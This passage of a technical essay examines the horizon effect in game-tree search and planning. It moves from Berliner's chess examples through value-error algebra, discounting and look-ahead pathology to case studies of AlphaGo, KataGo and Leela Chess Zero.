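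Belle earned a US master rating in 1983, ten years after Berliner's paper, and won a $5,000 prize from a fund that Berliner administered. Deep Thought won the next prize in 1989 for reaching a rating of 2500, a level at which a human can reasonably hope to become a grandmaster. By then Berliner had co-developed Hitech, which used custom chips to generate moves and shared first place in the 1986 computer world championship.

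IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) cites the deeper trees that faster hardware allowed as a key reason for Deep Blue's success, but it also discusses artificial games in which searching deeper leads to worse decisions.

Berliner was wrong about how strong these programs could become. He was partly right about what they would need. He had never asked for every line to reach 14 ply, and Deep Thought combined a broad search with much deeper searches of selected lines. He was also right that moving the horizon would not eliminate the effect. Marsland, writing after Deep Thought's success, still called the delaying of losses an "unresolved defect" and said that all programs exhibited it, though less visibly when they had a more knowledgeable quiescence search.

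Some arithmetic shows why greater depth makes delays rarer without ruling them out. In the trapped-bishop position, ...c4 comes on the second ply, and each diversion pushes it back by two. To hide it from a search of *d* ply, White needs *m* diversions such that

$$2 + 2m > d$$

Suppose each diversion loses a pawn. Hiding the bishop's loss takes one diversion in a three-ply search, two in a five-ply search and three in a seven-ply search. Three pawns are worth as much as the bishop, so at seven ply White gains nothing by delaying, even by the program's own scoring. The program might sacrifice up to eight pawns to delay the loss of a queen, which is worth 9 points. That could hide the loss from a 17-ply search if the position offered that many diversions.

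A premature gain involves no such loss. The program will take it whenever the better version lies beyond the horizon and the evaluation undervalues waiting. A search just deep enough to find the new queen in Berliner's endgame would still miss a gain that takes two ply longer. Depth should therefore reduce harmful delays more reliably than premature gains. This is an inference from how the search works, and none of the trials above tested it.

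### What became of the positive effect

Later writers mostly kept the name "horizon effect" but dropped Berliner's distinction between negative and positive effects. Marsland kept only the delaying form, while others used a broader definition. *Research Re* defines the horizon effect as the inability of an evaluation function to assess tactical features. *Giraffe* attributes it to cutting off every branch at the same distance from the root.

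*Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024), a paper on training data for the neural networks that evaluate chess positions, gives the example of a search that stops after winning a pawn, just before the loss of a rook. The program's gain isn't real, so the mistake is similar to Berliner's example of a queen capturing a defended rook. The broader definitions cover this kind of mistake, but not that of a program that correctly sees it can win a knight when it should wait to win a queen.

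The term fell out of use, but programs may still have been making the mistake, which the usual tests were unlikely to reveal. Problem sets like *Win at Chess* test whether a program can find a winning move that is already available, so they reward finding gains and seldom reward postponing them. Taking gains too early lowers a program's rating, but so does every other error, so ratings don't isolate this one. Greater depth and better evaluation must have removed many simple cases, including Berliner's endgame, but nobody in these trials counted how many remained.

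Modern programs still tend to search forcing lines more deeply. They search many moves to a reduced depth and, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, often use the old extension rules to decide which moves to exempt. A quiet move that prepares a larger gain may therefore get a shallower search than the capture that ends the opportunity. Whether this leads to a mistake depends on how well the evaluation judges the opportunity.

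How much taking the knight early matters also depends on what the evaluation measures. Berliner's program counted material, so winning a queen was worth far more than winning a knight. A value function trained only on wins, draws and losses might rate the two lines almost equally, because a bishop and knight can normally force checkmate against a lone king. Taking the knight early doesn't change the result if the program can carry out that checkmate, but otherwise it may turn a win into a draw.

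## What theory says about delaying losses and grabbing gains

The remedies in chess programs suggested that false scores at the horizon cause some of the errors Berliner described and that undervaluing patience causes others. Algebra shows how wrong a score has to be before a planner makes either mistake, and reveals two other mistakes that Berliner didn't name.

### The score of an h-step planner

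Take a planner that looks *h* steps ahead in an environment without chance or an opponent. It scores a first action by finding the best sequence of actions to follow it:

$$Q_h(s_0,a_0)=\max_{a_1,\dots,a_{h-1}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^h\,\hat V(s_h)\right]$$

The sum is the discounted reward inside the horizon, and V̂(s<sub>h</sub>) is the value function's estimate of the reward after it. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) uses this score to control simulated robots. A planner that only adds up the rewards inside the horizon is the special case in which V̂ is always zero.

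If V̂ is exact, it gives the total reward that would follow under the best possible play. With *h* = 1, the score is the first reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which is already the action's true value. With *h* = 2, the planner replaces the value of the next state with the highest available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the state after it. These are equal by definition, so the score stays the same, and the same substitution works at every depth.

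Both of Berliner's effects vanish when value estimates are exact, even for a planner that looks only one step ahead. The planner gains nothing by pushing a loss past the horizon, because the estimate at the horizon includes the full loss. It also doesn't overrate a small immediate gain, since its estimate for waiting includes the larger gain that would come later. If a learned planner has a good model and searches well, any horizon effect it shows must come from errors in its value estimates.

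Sikchi and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward such a planner can lose, which *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) restates:

$$\text{reward lost}\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma^h}\left[C+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^h\epsilon_v\right]$$

Here ε<sub>v</sub> is the largest error in the value function, ε<sub>p</sub> is the amount lost because the search misses the best sequence, and *C* covers errors in the model. If all three are zero, the planner loses nothing at any depth. If only the value function is wrong and γ is 0.99, the limit on the loss is 198 times ε<sub>v</sub> for a one-step planner, about 19 times for ten steps and about 1.2 times for a hundred. A longer horizon therefore makes the planner depend less on its value function, but it also adds steps at which the model can be wrong.

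These are worst cases, and many errors do no harm. An error matters when it is larger for some states than for others, and both of Berliner's effects occur only when there is an error of this kind.

### A loss of 3 and a gain of 5

Leave out discounting for now. A planner faces an unavoidable loss of 3. It can accept the loss at once, or it can pay 1 for a diversion that pushes the loss just past its horizon. (White had the same choice in the trapped-bishop position, where the bishop was worth 3 and the pawn 1.)

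Let *f* be the share of the hidden loss that the value estimate includes. Accepting the loss scores −3 and diverting scores −1 − 3*f*, so the planner diverts if *f* is below two-thirds, that is, if the estimate misses more than a third of the loss.

| Share of the loss in the estimate | Score for accepting | Score for diverting | True result of diverting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −1 | −4 | Divert |
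| Half | −3 | −2.5 | −4 | Divert |
| Four-fifths | −3 | −3.4 | −4 | Accept |

In general, the planner prefers a diversion that gives up *c* when its estimate misses more than a fraction *c*/*L* of a loss *L*. When *c* is small, the planner prefers the diversion even if its estimate is quite good. If *c* is 0.1, missing 4% of the loss is enough.

As in the trapped-bishop position, the planner faces the same choice each time it replans. Each diversion adds 1 to the loss, so after five diversions a loss of 3 has become a loss of 8. The planner keeps choosing diversions until it runs out of them or reaches a state where the estimate is better.

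For the positive effect, suppose the planner can take a gain of 1 now, but doing so forfeits a gain of 5 beyond the horizon. Grabbing scores 1 and waiting scores 5*f*, where *f* here is the share of the later gain that the estimate captures. The planner grabs if *f* is less than a fifth. In Berliner's endgame, the gains were 2 points now or 8 later, so the program would have waited if its evaluation had valued the unstoppable pawn at more than a quarter of its eventual worth.

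The planner grabs the smaller gain now only if its estimate misses more than four-fifths of the later gain, but it diverts if the estimate misses only a third of the loss. This comparison depends on the numbers I chose for the costs and gains. With a gain of 4 now against 5 later, missing slightly over a fifth of the later gain would be enough to make the planner grab.

 

Training should correct the delaying error more easily than the grabbing one. When a planner diverts, the loss still arrives, and the agent can learn from it. Suppose its estimate for the diverted state starts at 0 and each visit moves it a tenth of the way towards −3. After 11 visits the estimate covers more than two thirds of the loss, and the planner stops diverting. A planner that always grabs the gain of 1 never collects the 5, so it has no experience to teach it what waiting is worth. Even an accurate estimate of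 its own future play may not help, because if it would grab the 1 on the next step anyway, waiting is worth just 1 to it.

The value function therefore has to be exact for the best possible play, which is a stronger condition than being exact for the play that produced the training data. For example, the value function in the planning method *VPFlow* (2026) learns how long imperfect recorded play took to reach a goal, so its estimates reflect that play rather than the shortest route. An agent can get around the problem by exploring, or by searching deep enough to find the larger gain itself.

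### Four ways to mistime a consequence

A planner can err by moving a good or bad consequence earlier or later. Berliner named two of these four possible errors.

| | Moved later | Moved earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Negative horizon effect | Loss taken too early |
| Gain | Postponed gain | Positive horizon effect |

The unnamed errors, taking a loss too early and postponing a gain, also come from wrong estimates. Suppose an agent owes 3 and can settle the debt early for 4. If its value function overstates the later payment by more than a third, paying 4 now looks cheaper. Or suppose the agent can collect 5 now, and waiting a step carries a penalty of 1 but leaves the 5 available. If its value function overstates that remaining 5 by more than a fifth, waiting scores above 5 and the agent waits. It then faces the same choice on the next step and may never collect.

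In these examples, Berliner's two effects occur when the estimate undercounts what lies beyond the horizon, and the unnamed errors occur when it overcounts. An evaluation based mostly on material tends to undercount because it gives no weight to a capture it can't detect, which may be part of the reason Berliner noticed the effects he did. Such an evaluation could also overcount, as when a program valued a knight on e5 that Black could drive away, but that gain wasn't real, so its timing was not the problem. A learned value function can easily be wrong in either direction, so the unnamed errors are more of a concern for learned planners than they were for chess programs.

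A missed consequence doesn't fit any category in the table. An outcome beyond the horizon makes the choice wrong, but the planner has neither delayed nor hurried anything. If one corridor leads to a pit and another doesn't, a planner whose horizon ends before the pit may choose the wrong corridor. It hasn't delayed a loss, since the other corridor would have avoided the pit altogether.

We have to know what the rewards represent to tell a premature gain from a missed consequence, because the planner's arithmetic is the same in both cases. For example, an agent might take a reward of 1 and forfeit a reward of 5. Under Berliner's strict conditions, this is a premature grab only if the 5 was a better version of the same gain. If the 5 was an unrelated reward down another path, the agent missed a consequence.

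### When delay is correct

With discounting, putting off a loss has real value. Delaying a loss *L* by *n* steps is worth

$$L\,(1-\gamma^n)$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a loss of 3 by ten steps increases the return by about 0.29. A diversion that achieves this delay is correct if it reduces the return by 0.2, but a mistake if it reduces the return by 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, the same delay increases the return by about 1.95, so a diversion that reduces the return by 1 is correct.

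The agent can even be right to delay the loss forever. If it takes a penalty of 1 every ten steps with γ = 0.9, the discounted penalties total about 1.54, which is less than the loss of 3. An observer who added up the penalties without discounting would conclude that the agent was wasting more and more to avoid a small loss. With γ = 0.99, the observer would be right, since the discounted penalties total about 10.5.

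Discounting can also justify taking a small gain early. Waiting for a gain of 5 is better than taking 1 now only if the 5 comes within 15 steps at γ = 0.9, or within about 160 at γ = 0.99.

### Putting things off for ever

These examples all use geometric discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same number. An agent that discounts this way and plans accurately has no reason to abandon its plan just because time has passed. Other ways of discounting can make an agent change its plan at every step.

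Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, analyse an example from the economist George Akerlof, who kept putting off sending a package. The person in the example is present-biased, meaning that the effort of sending the package feels larger on the day itself. If sending it has a one-off cost of 3, each day of delay adds a cost of 1, and present bias doubles the cost of sending it today, then sending it today seems to cost 6 and sending it tomorrow seems to cost 4. The person decides to wait, then faces the same comparison tomorrow and waits again.

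As in the horizon example, the person repeatedly incurs a cost of 1 to delay an unavoidable cost of 3. But this person already knows about the whole cost, so looking further ahead wouldn't help. Kleinberg and Oren also proved that in their model, a present-biased planner can waste a very large multiple of the necessary cost only if the task contains a large structure of this kind.

An artificial planner can postpone a gain in a similar way. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes a tree-search planner with an exact model of a small environment. One action gave an immediate reward of 4. The other gave nothing until the planner had chosen it six times in a row, when it gave 1,000. The planner looked ten steps ahead, far enough to find the large reward.

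With geometric discounting, the agent never departed from its plan. Over 200 steps it collected 792 when γ was 0.4 or less and 33,000 when γ was 0.6 or more. Lamont and colleagues then tried hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward *d* steps away the weight 1/(1 + κ*d*). With κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then start on the 1,000, so it never did start. It collected 792, and they describe it as "eternally procrastinating".

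This is a postponed gain, which neither of Berliner's terms covers. The experiment shows that the behaviour is possible but gives little reason to think it is common. The experimenters tried values of κ from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2, and the agent procrastinated only at 1.8. The agent also had the true model from the start, so it was not a learned planner.

Receding-horizon replanning can cause endless delay without any unusual discounting. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* describes an agent that can claim a single reward at any step. The reward at step *k* is (*k* − 1)/*k*, so it grows from 0 towards 1 as the agent waits. An agent that looks ten steps ahead plans at step 1 to claim 0.9 at step 10. At step 2 its horizon reaches step 11, where the reward is slightly larger, so it plans to wait until then. It postpones again at every later step and never claims the reward. *A Theory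 of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives a similar case and calls the result "obviously the worst possible behaviour".

A longer horizon doesn't cure this, because the end of the plan still moves away at every step. A fixed deadline does cure it. An agent that knows it will stop at step 100 claims 0.99 at that step. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) states more generally that a sliding horizon of fixed size leads to inconsistent plans, while a fixed lifetime doesn't. Geometric discounting also works here. With γ = 0.99, waiting stops being worthwhile at step 10, and the agent claims 0.9. Similarly, the world-model controller of Bansal and colleagues can approach a goal without reaching it, because its deadline resets whenever it replans.

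Exact values rule out Berliner's two effects, but they rule out endless postponement only if the task has an end or the agent discounts. Without either, the exact value of waiting for the growing reward is always 1, because the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes. Claiming the reward always gives slightly less, so a planner with a perfect value function would wait forever and receive nothing.

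### How much a short search can miss

Wang and colleagues worked out how badly a planner can do if it looks *k* steps ahead in a task of *H* steps and counts all later rewards as zero. They designed an environment with a series of junctions, at each of which the planner chooses between a good path and a decoy. Neither path gives any reward for *k* steps. On the next step, the good path gives the maximum reward, *R*<sub>max</sub>, and the decoy still gives nothing. Both paths then lead to the next junction.

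Within its horizon, the planner scores both paths at zero. A separate score for how plausible each action looks breaks the tie, and Wang and colleagues set it to favour the decoy. The planner picks the decoy every time and earns nothing, so it loses

$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 21 steps, a planner that looks four steps ahead loses four maximum rewards, and one that looks nine steps ahead loses two. Replanning doesn't help, because by the time the reward comes into view the planner is already on the wrong path.

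Considering more alternatives at each step doesn't reliably help either. Wang and colleagues analysed beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial plans. If it keeps eight and ranks them by how good each step looks on its own, nine attractive decoys are enough to make it discard the one good plan. Their experiments with language models test how often real agents fall for similar decoys.

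The junctions are a clean example of a missed consequence, because the planner doesn't put off a loss and the decoy offers no gain to grab. Even a very inaccurate value function would solve the problem if it ranked the good path slightly above the decoy. The formula shows that a short search can do badly, but the loss comes entirely from the missing value estimate, so the result isn't evidence about whether Berliner's effects are common.

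Many standard test environments are also much easier than the worst case. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) compiled complete tables of the states and rewards in 155 environments, including Atari games, other video games and small grid worlds. They asked how far ahead a planner has to search to find the best next action if it estimates the rewards beyond that point by playing randomly. In about two-thirds of the environments, the planner could find it by looking just one action ahead and using random play to estimate what followed.

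That is a surprisingly weak requirement, since random play is a very poor guide to what a good player would achieve. Agents can therefore do well in many benchmarks without looking far ahead, so good scores there are weak evidence against horizon effects. Laidlaw and colleagues limited the tasks to between 10 and 200 steps, and short-sighted agents may do worse on longer ones.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

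If value errors cause horizon effects, a deeper search should help because it relies less on the estimates, and it often does. But searching deeper can also lead to worse decisions, an effect known since 1980 and called look-ahead pathology. Researchers first found it in artificial board games. Later work linked it to games with many moves per position, evaluations with only a few possible values, and neighbouring positions whose true values are only weakly related. *Learning to Play* says the pathology is uncommon in practice.

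*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* reports the same problem in Monte-Carlo tree search, from which MuZero's search developed. The researchers generated games in which they controlled how often an inferior move turns a won position into a lost one. When every inferior move did so, more search made decisions worse under all the settings they tried, but the problem almost disappeared when only half did.

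This type of search can fail even with perfect values, because it averages the results below a move. Suppose each position has ten moves, only one move keeps a win, and the search explores all moves equally. One ply after a move that keeps the player's win, all the positions are wins for the player. One ply after a move that loses it, 90% are, because only one of the opponent's replies punishes the mistake. A ply further on, the player must again find the only good move, so the shares of winning positions fall to 10% and 9%. After another ply they are 91% and 90.9%. The averages become almost impossible to tell apart, even though minimax would pick the winning move every time.

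In practice the search concentrates on promising moves, which limits the damage. The proof assumes that the search explores far more evenly than usual, although the experimenters often saw the problem under milder settings. The result still limits the earlier argument that exact values remove Berliner's effects, which holds for a planner that scores a state by its best continuation but not necessarily for one that averages over continuations.

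The link between search and value errors is clearer in trained agents. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added a tree search with a perfect simulator to agents that already played Atari games well. Contrary to their expectations, scores often fell, sometimes to the level of random play, and the drop was worst when the search looked only one step ahead. In Frostbite, the one-step search agreed with the original agent's choice in only about 2% of states.

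This happened because the agents had learned accurate values only for situations they usually encountered. In one frame of Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, the agent was about to miss the ball and the best action was to move left. Its value estimate after moving left was realistically low. Its estimates for the other actions, which it had rarely tried in that position, were too high, so the search selected a move to the right.

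Searching more options makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose ten actions are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average, and a planner that maximizes will choose that action. Hallak and colleagues subtracted a penalty from action values that looked unreliable. With this correction, scores rose as the search went deeper. At four steps they were often more than double those of the original agents, though the experimenters had tuned the size of the penalty.

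Moving right in Breakout offered no real gain, so the failure was neither a harmful delay nor a premature grab. But the experiment shows that correcting the estimates can change a planner's behaviour without any change to its model or depth. *VPFlow* reports a similar pattern in a planner with a learned model. On some datasets, more rounds of planning first raised the success rate and then lowered it, while the planner's predicted advantage kept rising. The developers suspect that the search was exploiting errors in the model and the value estimates.

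Searching deeper may also make no difference. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that it made none for a trained agent in a card game, where most of the benefit of searching came from evaluating complete plans for the current turn.

### Telling the cases apart

Because the causes of a short-sighted choice respond differently to changes in the planner, an experimenter can try to tell them apart by changing the horizon, correcting the value estimates, or changing the discount factor, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

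| Behaviour | Longer horizon | Corrected estimates | Discount factor nearer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative horizon effect | Stops when no diversion can hide the loss | Stops | Usually continues |
| Positive horizon effect | Stops when the better gain is in view | Stops | Usually continues |
| Missed consequence | Stops when the outcome is in view | Stops | Usually continues |
| Delay that discounting justifies | Continues | Continues | Stops when the delay costs more than it is worth |
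| Delay from present bias | Continues | Continues | Continues until the bias is removed |

The easiest way to test a tree search or a world-model controller for a horizon effect is to change the horizon, but the result can mislead. A deeper search may alter behaviour because it finds more overestimated states, as in the Atari experiments. The test is more convincing if the experimenter predicts the depth at which the behaviour should stop. A language-model agent has no horizon setting, so the experimenter can instead change the task to bring the loss or the larger gain a few steps closer.

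Correcting the learned value estimates tests more directly whether they cause the delay. In a small environment, the experimenter can calculate exact values and substitute them for the learned ones without changing the search depth. Laidlaw and colleagues' tables would allow this for games of moderate size. If the planner still sacrifices something to delay the loss, the cause must be its model, its search or its discounting.

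A value function learns totals for a particular discount factor, so changing γ in the planner without recalculating the values would introduce a new error. With recalculated values, the discount test separates a mistaken delay from a justified one. Suppose an agent gives up 0.2 in reward to delay a loss of 3 by ten steps. At γ = 0.99 this is correct, but at γ = 0.999 the delay is worth only 0.03 and the agent should stop delaying the loss.

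None of these tests can distinguish between the failures in the first three rows of the table, because a longer horizon or better estimates should fix all three. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to make the planner take the other option and check the result against Berliner's strict conditions. If the other option avoids the bad outcome altogether, or leads to an unrelated reward, the planner missed a consequence.

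No published study seems to have sorted the failures of trained agents by Berliner's two effects. The closest is *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which sorts 6,967 mistakes into 88 categories of its own.

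## Observed play in Go, chess and video games

A recorded game usually provides only the moves, sometimes with the program's own estimates. It can prove that a trained planner behaved in a certain way, but several causes may fit the same moves. Testing these causes by changing the planner's horizon or correcting its value estimates requires access to the planner. People also tend to retell the strangest games, so the well-known cases are a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs.

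### AlphaGo's mistake at move 79

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo chose its moves with a Monte-Carlo tree search guided by two trained networks, one that suggested moves and one that estimated the chance of winning. In March 2016 it played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won the first three. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. Then Lee, playing White, wedged a stone into the centre at move 78, AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and it resigned after move 180.

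The mistake and the strange moves that came later need separate explanations. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who commentated on the match, reviewed the game afterwards and concluded that move 78 shouldn't have worked (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a discussion among Go players, Solomon argued that AlphaGo would have done better to reply on the point right beside the one it chose. If they are right, AlphaGo could have avoided the damage, so move 79 looks like a missed consequence rather than a negative horizon effect.

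AlphaGo took several moves to detect the problem. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) relays an account from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that the value network put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79 and that this estimate collapsed only at move 87. AlphaGo therefore made four moves (79, 81, 83 and 85) while its estimates were badly wrong. It had also given Lee's move a probability of less than 1 in 10,000, so its search had probably spent little time on the replies beforehand. Players in the forum discussion said that AlphaGo took its usual minute or so to answer.

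DeepMind's own explanation of game 4 included Berliner's term. AlphaGo's developer Aja Huang showed a slide about the game in a June 2016 talk, and a forum member copied it out in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a thread started by another member, wineandgolover. The slide listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. One was a horizon effect, because the answer was too deep in the tree, and the other was a weakness of the value network, because the training data contained too few similar positions. According to the slide, the latest version no longer had the problem.

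Huang used "horizon effect" in the broad sense that many later writers adopted, since his slide mentions neither a delayed loss nor a premature gain. His two causes also work together, because a search that stops too early does harm only if the value network misjudges the position where it stops.

David Silver, who led AlphaGo's development, called such persistent misjudgments "delusions". In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, published in Communications of the ACM, he describes collecting 100 positions that produced them. AlphaZero, a successor that learned without human games, judged all 100 correctly by the end of its training, though the developers had added nothing aimed at those positions. When they repeated the training from scratch, the delusions disappeared in roughly the same order. This is good evidence that more training can correct them. But training improves both the value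 estimates and the choice of moves to search, so these results don't show which of Huang's two explanations mattered more.

Silver has also said that before the match, the team found delusions in about one AlphaGo game in five. Such figures are rare, and this one includes all lasting misjudgments, not just horizon effects.

### The threats that didn't work

After its estimate collapsed, AlphaGo began to play badly in a different way. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* describes strange moves late in the game that lost points and seemed intended to test Lee, who was in overtime but answered accurately. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016) singles out moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute. Such a move either loses points or uses up an opportunity that might have been valuable later.

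AlphaGo's play resembles White's in the trapped-bishop position. The program has detected that its position is bad, and it makes forcing moves that give something up and don't help. If the search could push Lee's advantage past its horizon by inserting a threat and a reply, AlphaGo would be showing the negative horizon effect.

Kierulf, who developed SmartGo, proposed another mechanism. He thought AlphaGo's search found the correct answer to each threat, but a Monte-Carlo tree search also tries other replies and averages the results. Some of those replies ignore the threat, which would be a disaster for the opponent, so even a few of them can raise the average.

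Suppose AlphaGo has a 20% chance of winning. After a threat and the correct answer, its chance falls to 18%, but if the opponent plays elsewhere it rises to 90%. If the search spends 95% of its effort on the correct answer and 5% on the others, the average is

$$0.95\times 18\% + 0.05\times 90\% = 21.6\%$$

The threat now looks better than playing normally. Minimax would score the threat at 18%, its value after the correct reply, and reject it. In this example, the threat looks worthwhile whenever more than about 3% of the search goes to bad replies. Kierulf suggested using minimax for threats, because whether an opponent answers one is a yes-or-no decision and shouldn't be treated as a statistical uncertainty.

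Both explanations predict that AlphaGo would choose forcing moves, so we would need its internal estimates to tell them apart. Under the negative horizon effect, AlphaGo should rate its position higher after the threat and the correct answer than before, because the exchange has hidden part of the loss. Under Kierulf's explanation, it should rate the position the same or lower, and the threat scores well only because the search averages over the opponent's possible replies. Kierulf believed that the value network would rate the exchange as harmful, which would support his explanation, but he was an outsider writing on the day of the game and didn't have the figures.

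AlphaGo's goal also complicates the comparison. Its training rewarded winning regardless of margin, so losing by 20 points was no worse than losing by one. If Lee's position was already winning against any defence, the wasted points didn't leave AlphaGo worse off, as Berliner's definition requires. In that case, the threats were errors only if they reduced the chance that Lee would make a mistake later. Kierulf thought they did, since they used up opportunities, but the game record isn't enough to determine by how much.

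At move 58 of the next game, AlphaGo made an exchange that let Lee capture a group of its stones, and many people watching thought it had blundered again. In *Challenge Match*, Fan, Gu and Zhou found in the program's data that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. They still considered the move foolish for a player looking for the best move. But AlphaGo was not behind, the dead stones turned out to be useful, and it went on to win. Without the estimates, an observer could easily have put moves 58 and 87 in the same category.

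### How Go programs play when the result is nearly certain

Other programs behaved much as AlphaGo did. In *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, macelee (2016) describes playing about 30 games against Go programs. In several games against Crazy Stone, he built a lead of a few points, and the program then started playing "insane moves" and lost by more than 100 points. He also noticed that the programs gave points away easily when they were ahead.

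A win-or-lose reward can explain why a program gives points away while ahead, since the margin of victory doesn't affect the reward. A negative horizon effect can't, because there is no loss to delay. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) attributes weak endgame moves by AlphaGo's successors to this reward, and notes that Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, makes them too. The same reward would give a program no reason to save points when it is far behind, which may explain some of the seemingly desperate play in game 4.

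Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, give a formula that shows why. They model a player's chance of winning as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha+x)}}$$

where α is the expected lead in points, x is any bonus added to the player's score, and β measures how certain the lead is. Take β = 1 and no bonus. In an even game, losing one point lowers the chance of winning from 50% to about 27%. For a player who is already ten points behind, losing another lowers it from 0.0045% to 0.0017%. The second point is worth as much on the board, but the difference is so small that ordinary errors in the search can easily hide it.

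Go programmers had an older remedy for this. They added imaginary points to the losing side's score until the game looked close, so the program would play sensible moves and wait for a real mistake. Kierulf said SmartGo did this, but he doubted the method would suit AlphaGo, whose value network estimated who was winning but not by how much.

Morandin and colleagues trained their program SAI to estimate both α and β, which lets it shift the score in this way. At its most extreme setting, SAI treats every position as even and plays for every point. On a 9×9 board, it made fewer poor moves than Leela Zero and could recover from very large disadvantages against weaker opponents. This supports the view that the reward causes much of the careless play. It doesn't show that refutable threats had the same cause, because the SAI experiments didn't test for those specifically.

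KataGo, a widely used open-source program, gives the score a small role in its goal. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced it, the program maximizes

$$\operatorname{sign}(x)+c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

Here x is the final margin, x<sub>0</sub> the currently expected margin, b the width of the board, and c a weight that was 0.4 for most of the main training run. The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. On a full-sized board, finishing ten points below the expected margin lowers the score term by about 0.12, while turning a win into a loss lowers the first term by 2. KataGo will therefore give up points to protect a win, but the score term still rewards saving them when the result is settled. The developer added the score term mainly to make the program more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps.

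AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review of game 4 with KataGo, reports that KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after Lee's move 78. So a later program handles the position that AlphaGo misjudged. But because KataGo never falls behind in this line, the review doesn't show whether it would play hopeless threats from AlphaGo's position at move 87.

### KataGo against perfect play

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used endgame puzzles that an exact solver can solve completely, because famous games rarely have a known right answer. The original set has 22 puzzles in which White wins by half a point with perfect play. With its stronger network and a search of 100 visits to positions in the tree, KataGo chose a winning move about 74% of the time. On a set of generally easier positions taken from perfect play, it kept the win in 90.8% of its games against the solver.

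In endgames with several long corridors of similar value, KataGo often takes a simple capture that is worth slightly less than the best move. Husna and Müller attribute this to a network that hasn't learned the relative values of the moves, which makes it a mistake about which gain is bigger, not about when to take it. The error resembles a positive horizon effect because KataGo takes a visible gain when a larger one is available. But in Berliner's endgame example, the larger gain was a better version of the smaller one and could still be taken later. In a Go endgame, the opponent can usually take the larger gain next, and the two gains may be in different parts of the board.

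Searching longer often failed to help. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo spent almost all of its first 25,600 visits on a losing move, and it still hadn't found the win after more than 200,000. In another, a short search found a winning move, but a longer one abandoned it for a losing one. KataGo gave the winning and losing moves in that puzzle similarly high chances of success, so the search had little to guide it. In these cases, the program's estimates directed the search away from wins it could have found with unlimited time.

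### Plaskett's puzzle

A chess puzzle provides a more detailed record of a search that examined the wrong moves. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in 1970, and the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White can force checkmate but, already behind in material, must let Black capture a knight on the third move. In the original version, Black can escape the checkmate, although White still wins. Placing one of Black's knights on h8 instead fixes this flaw and leaves a forced mate in 15 moves.

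In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave the repaired puzzle to two engines. Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, uses a Monte-Carlo tree search and trained networks. Stockfish 14 uses a much faster alpha-beta search with a small trained network for evaluation.

Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the mate. About 92.5% of them followed the capture 1.Nxe3, and 7.4% followed the winning check, 1.Nf6+. Its policy network had initially given the capture a probability of 15.8% and the check 7.4%. The imbalance grew during the search because lines after the check looked bad unless the search reached the end of the mating sequence. When the search ended, Leela still estimated White's chance of winning after 1.Nf6+ at 4.9%.

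When Maharaj and colleagues played the winning first move for Leela, it found the mate after 5.5 million positions. In the original search, Leela had already examined about 4.4 million positions after that move (7.4% of 60 million), so the contrast is smaller than it first appears. If that share had stayed the same, a search of around 74 million positions would have been enough. But the share could also have kept falling, and the mate might then have taken much longer to find.

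This was a missed consequence. White had no unavoidable loss to delay, and the capture on e3 wasn't an early version of the checkmate. The capture takes material, but Stockfish scored it as losing for White by about three pawns, so it wasn't a premature grab either. We also don't know that Leela would have played it. The list of its five highest-rated moves starts with promoting a pawn to a rook and omits 1.Nxe3, and Maharaj and colleagues don't explain how that fits with the 92.5%.

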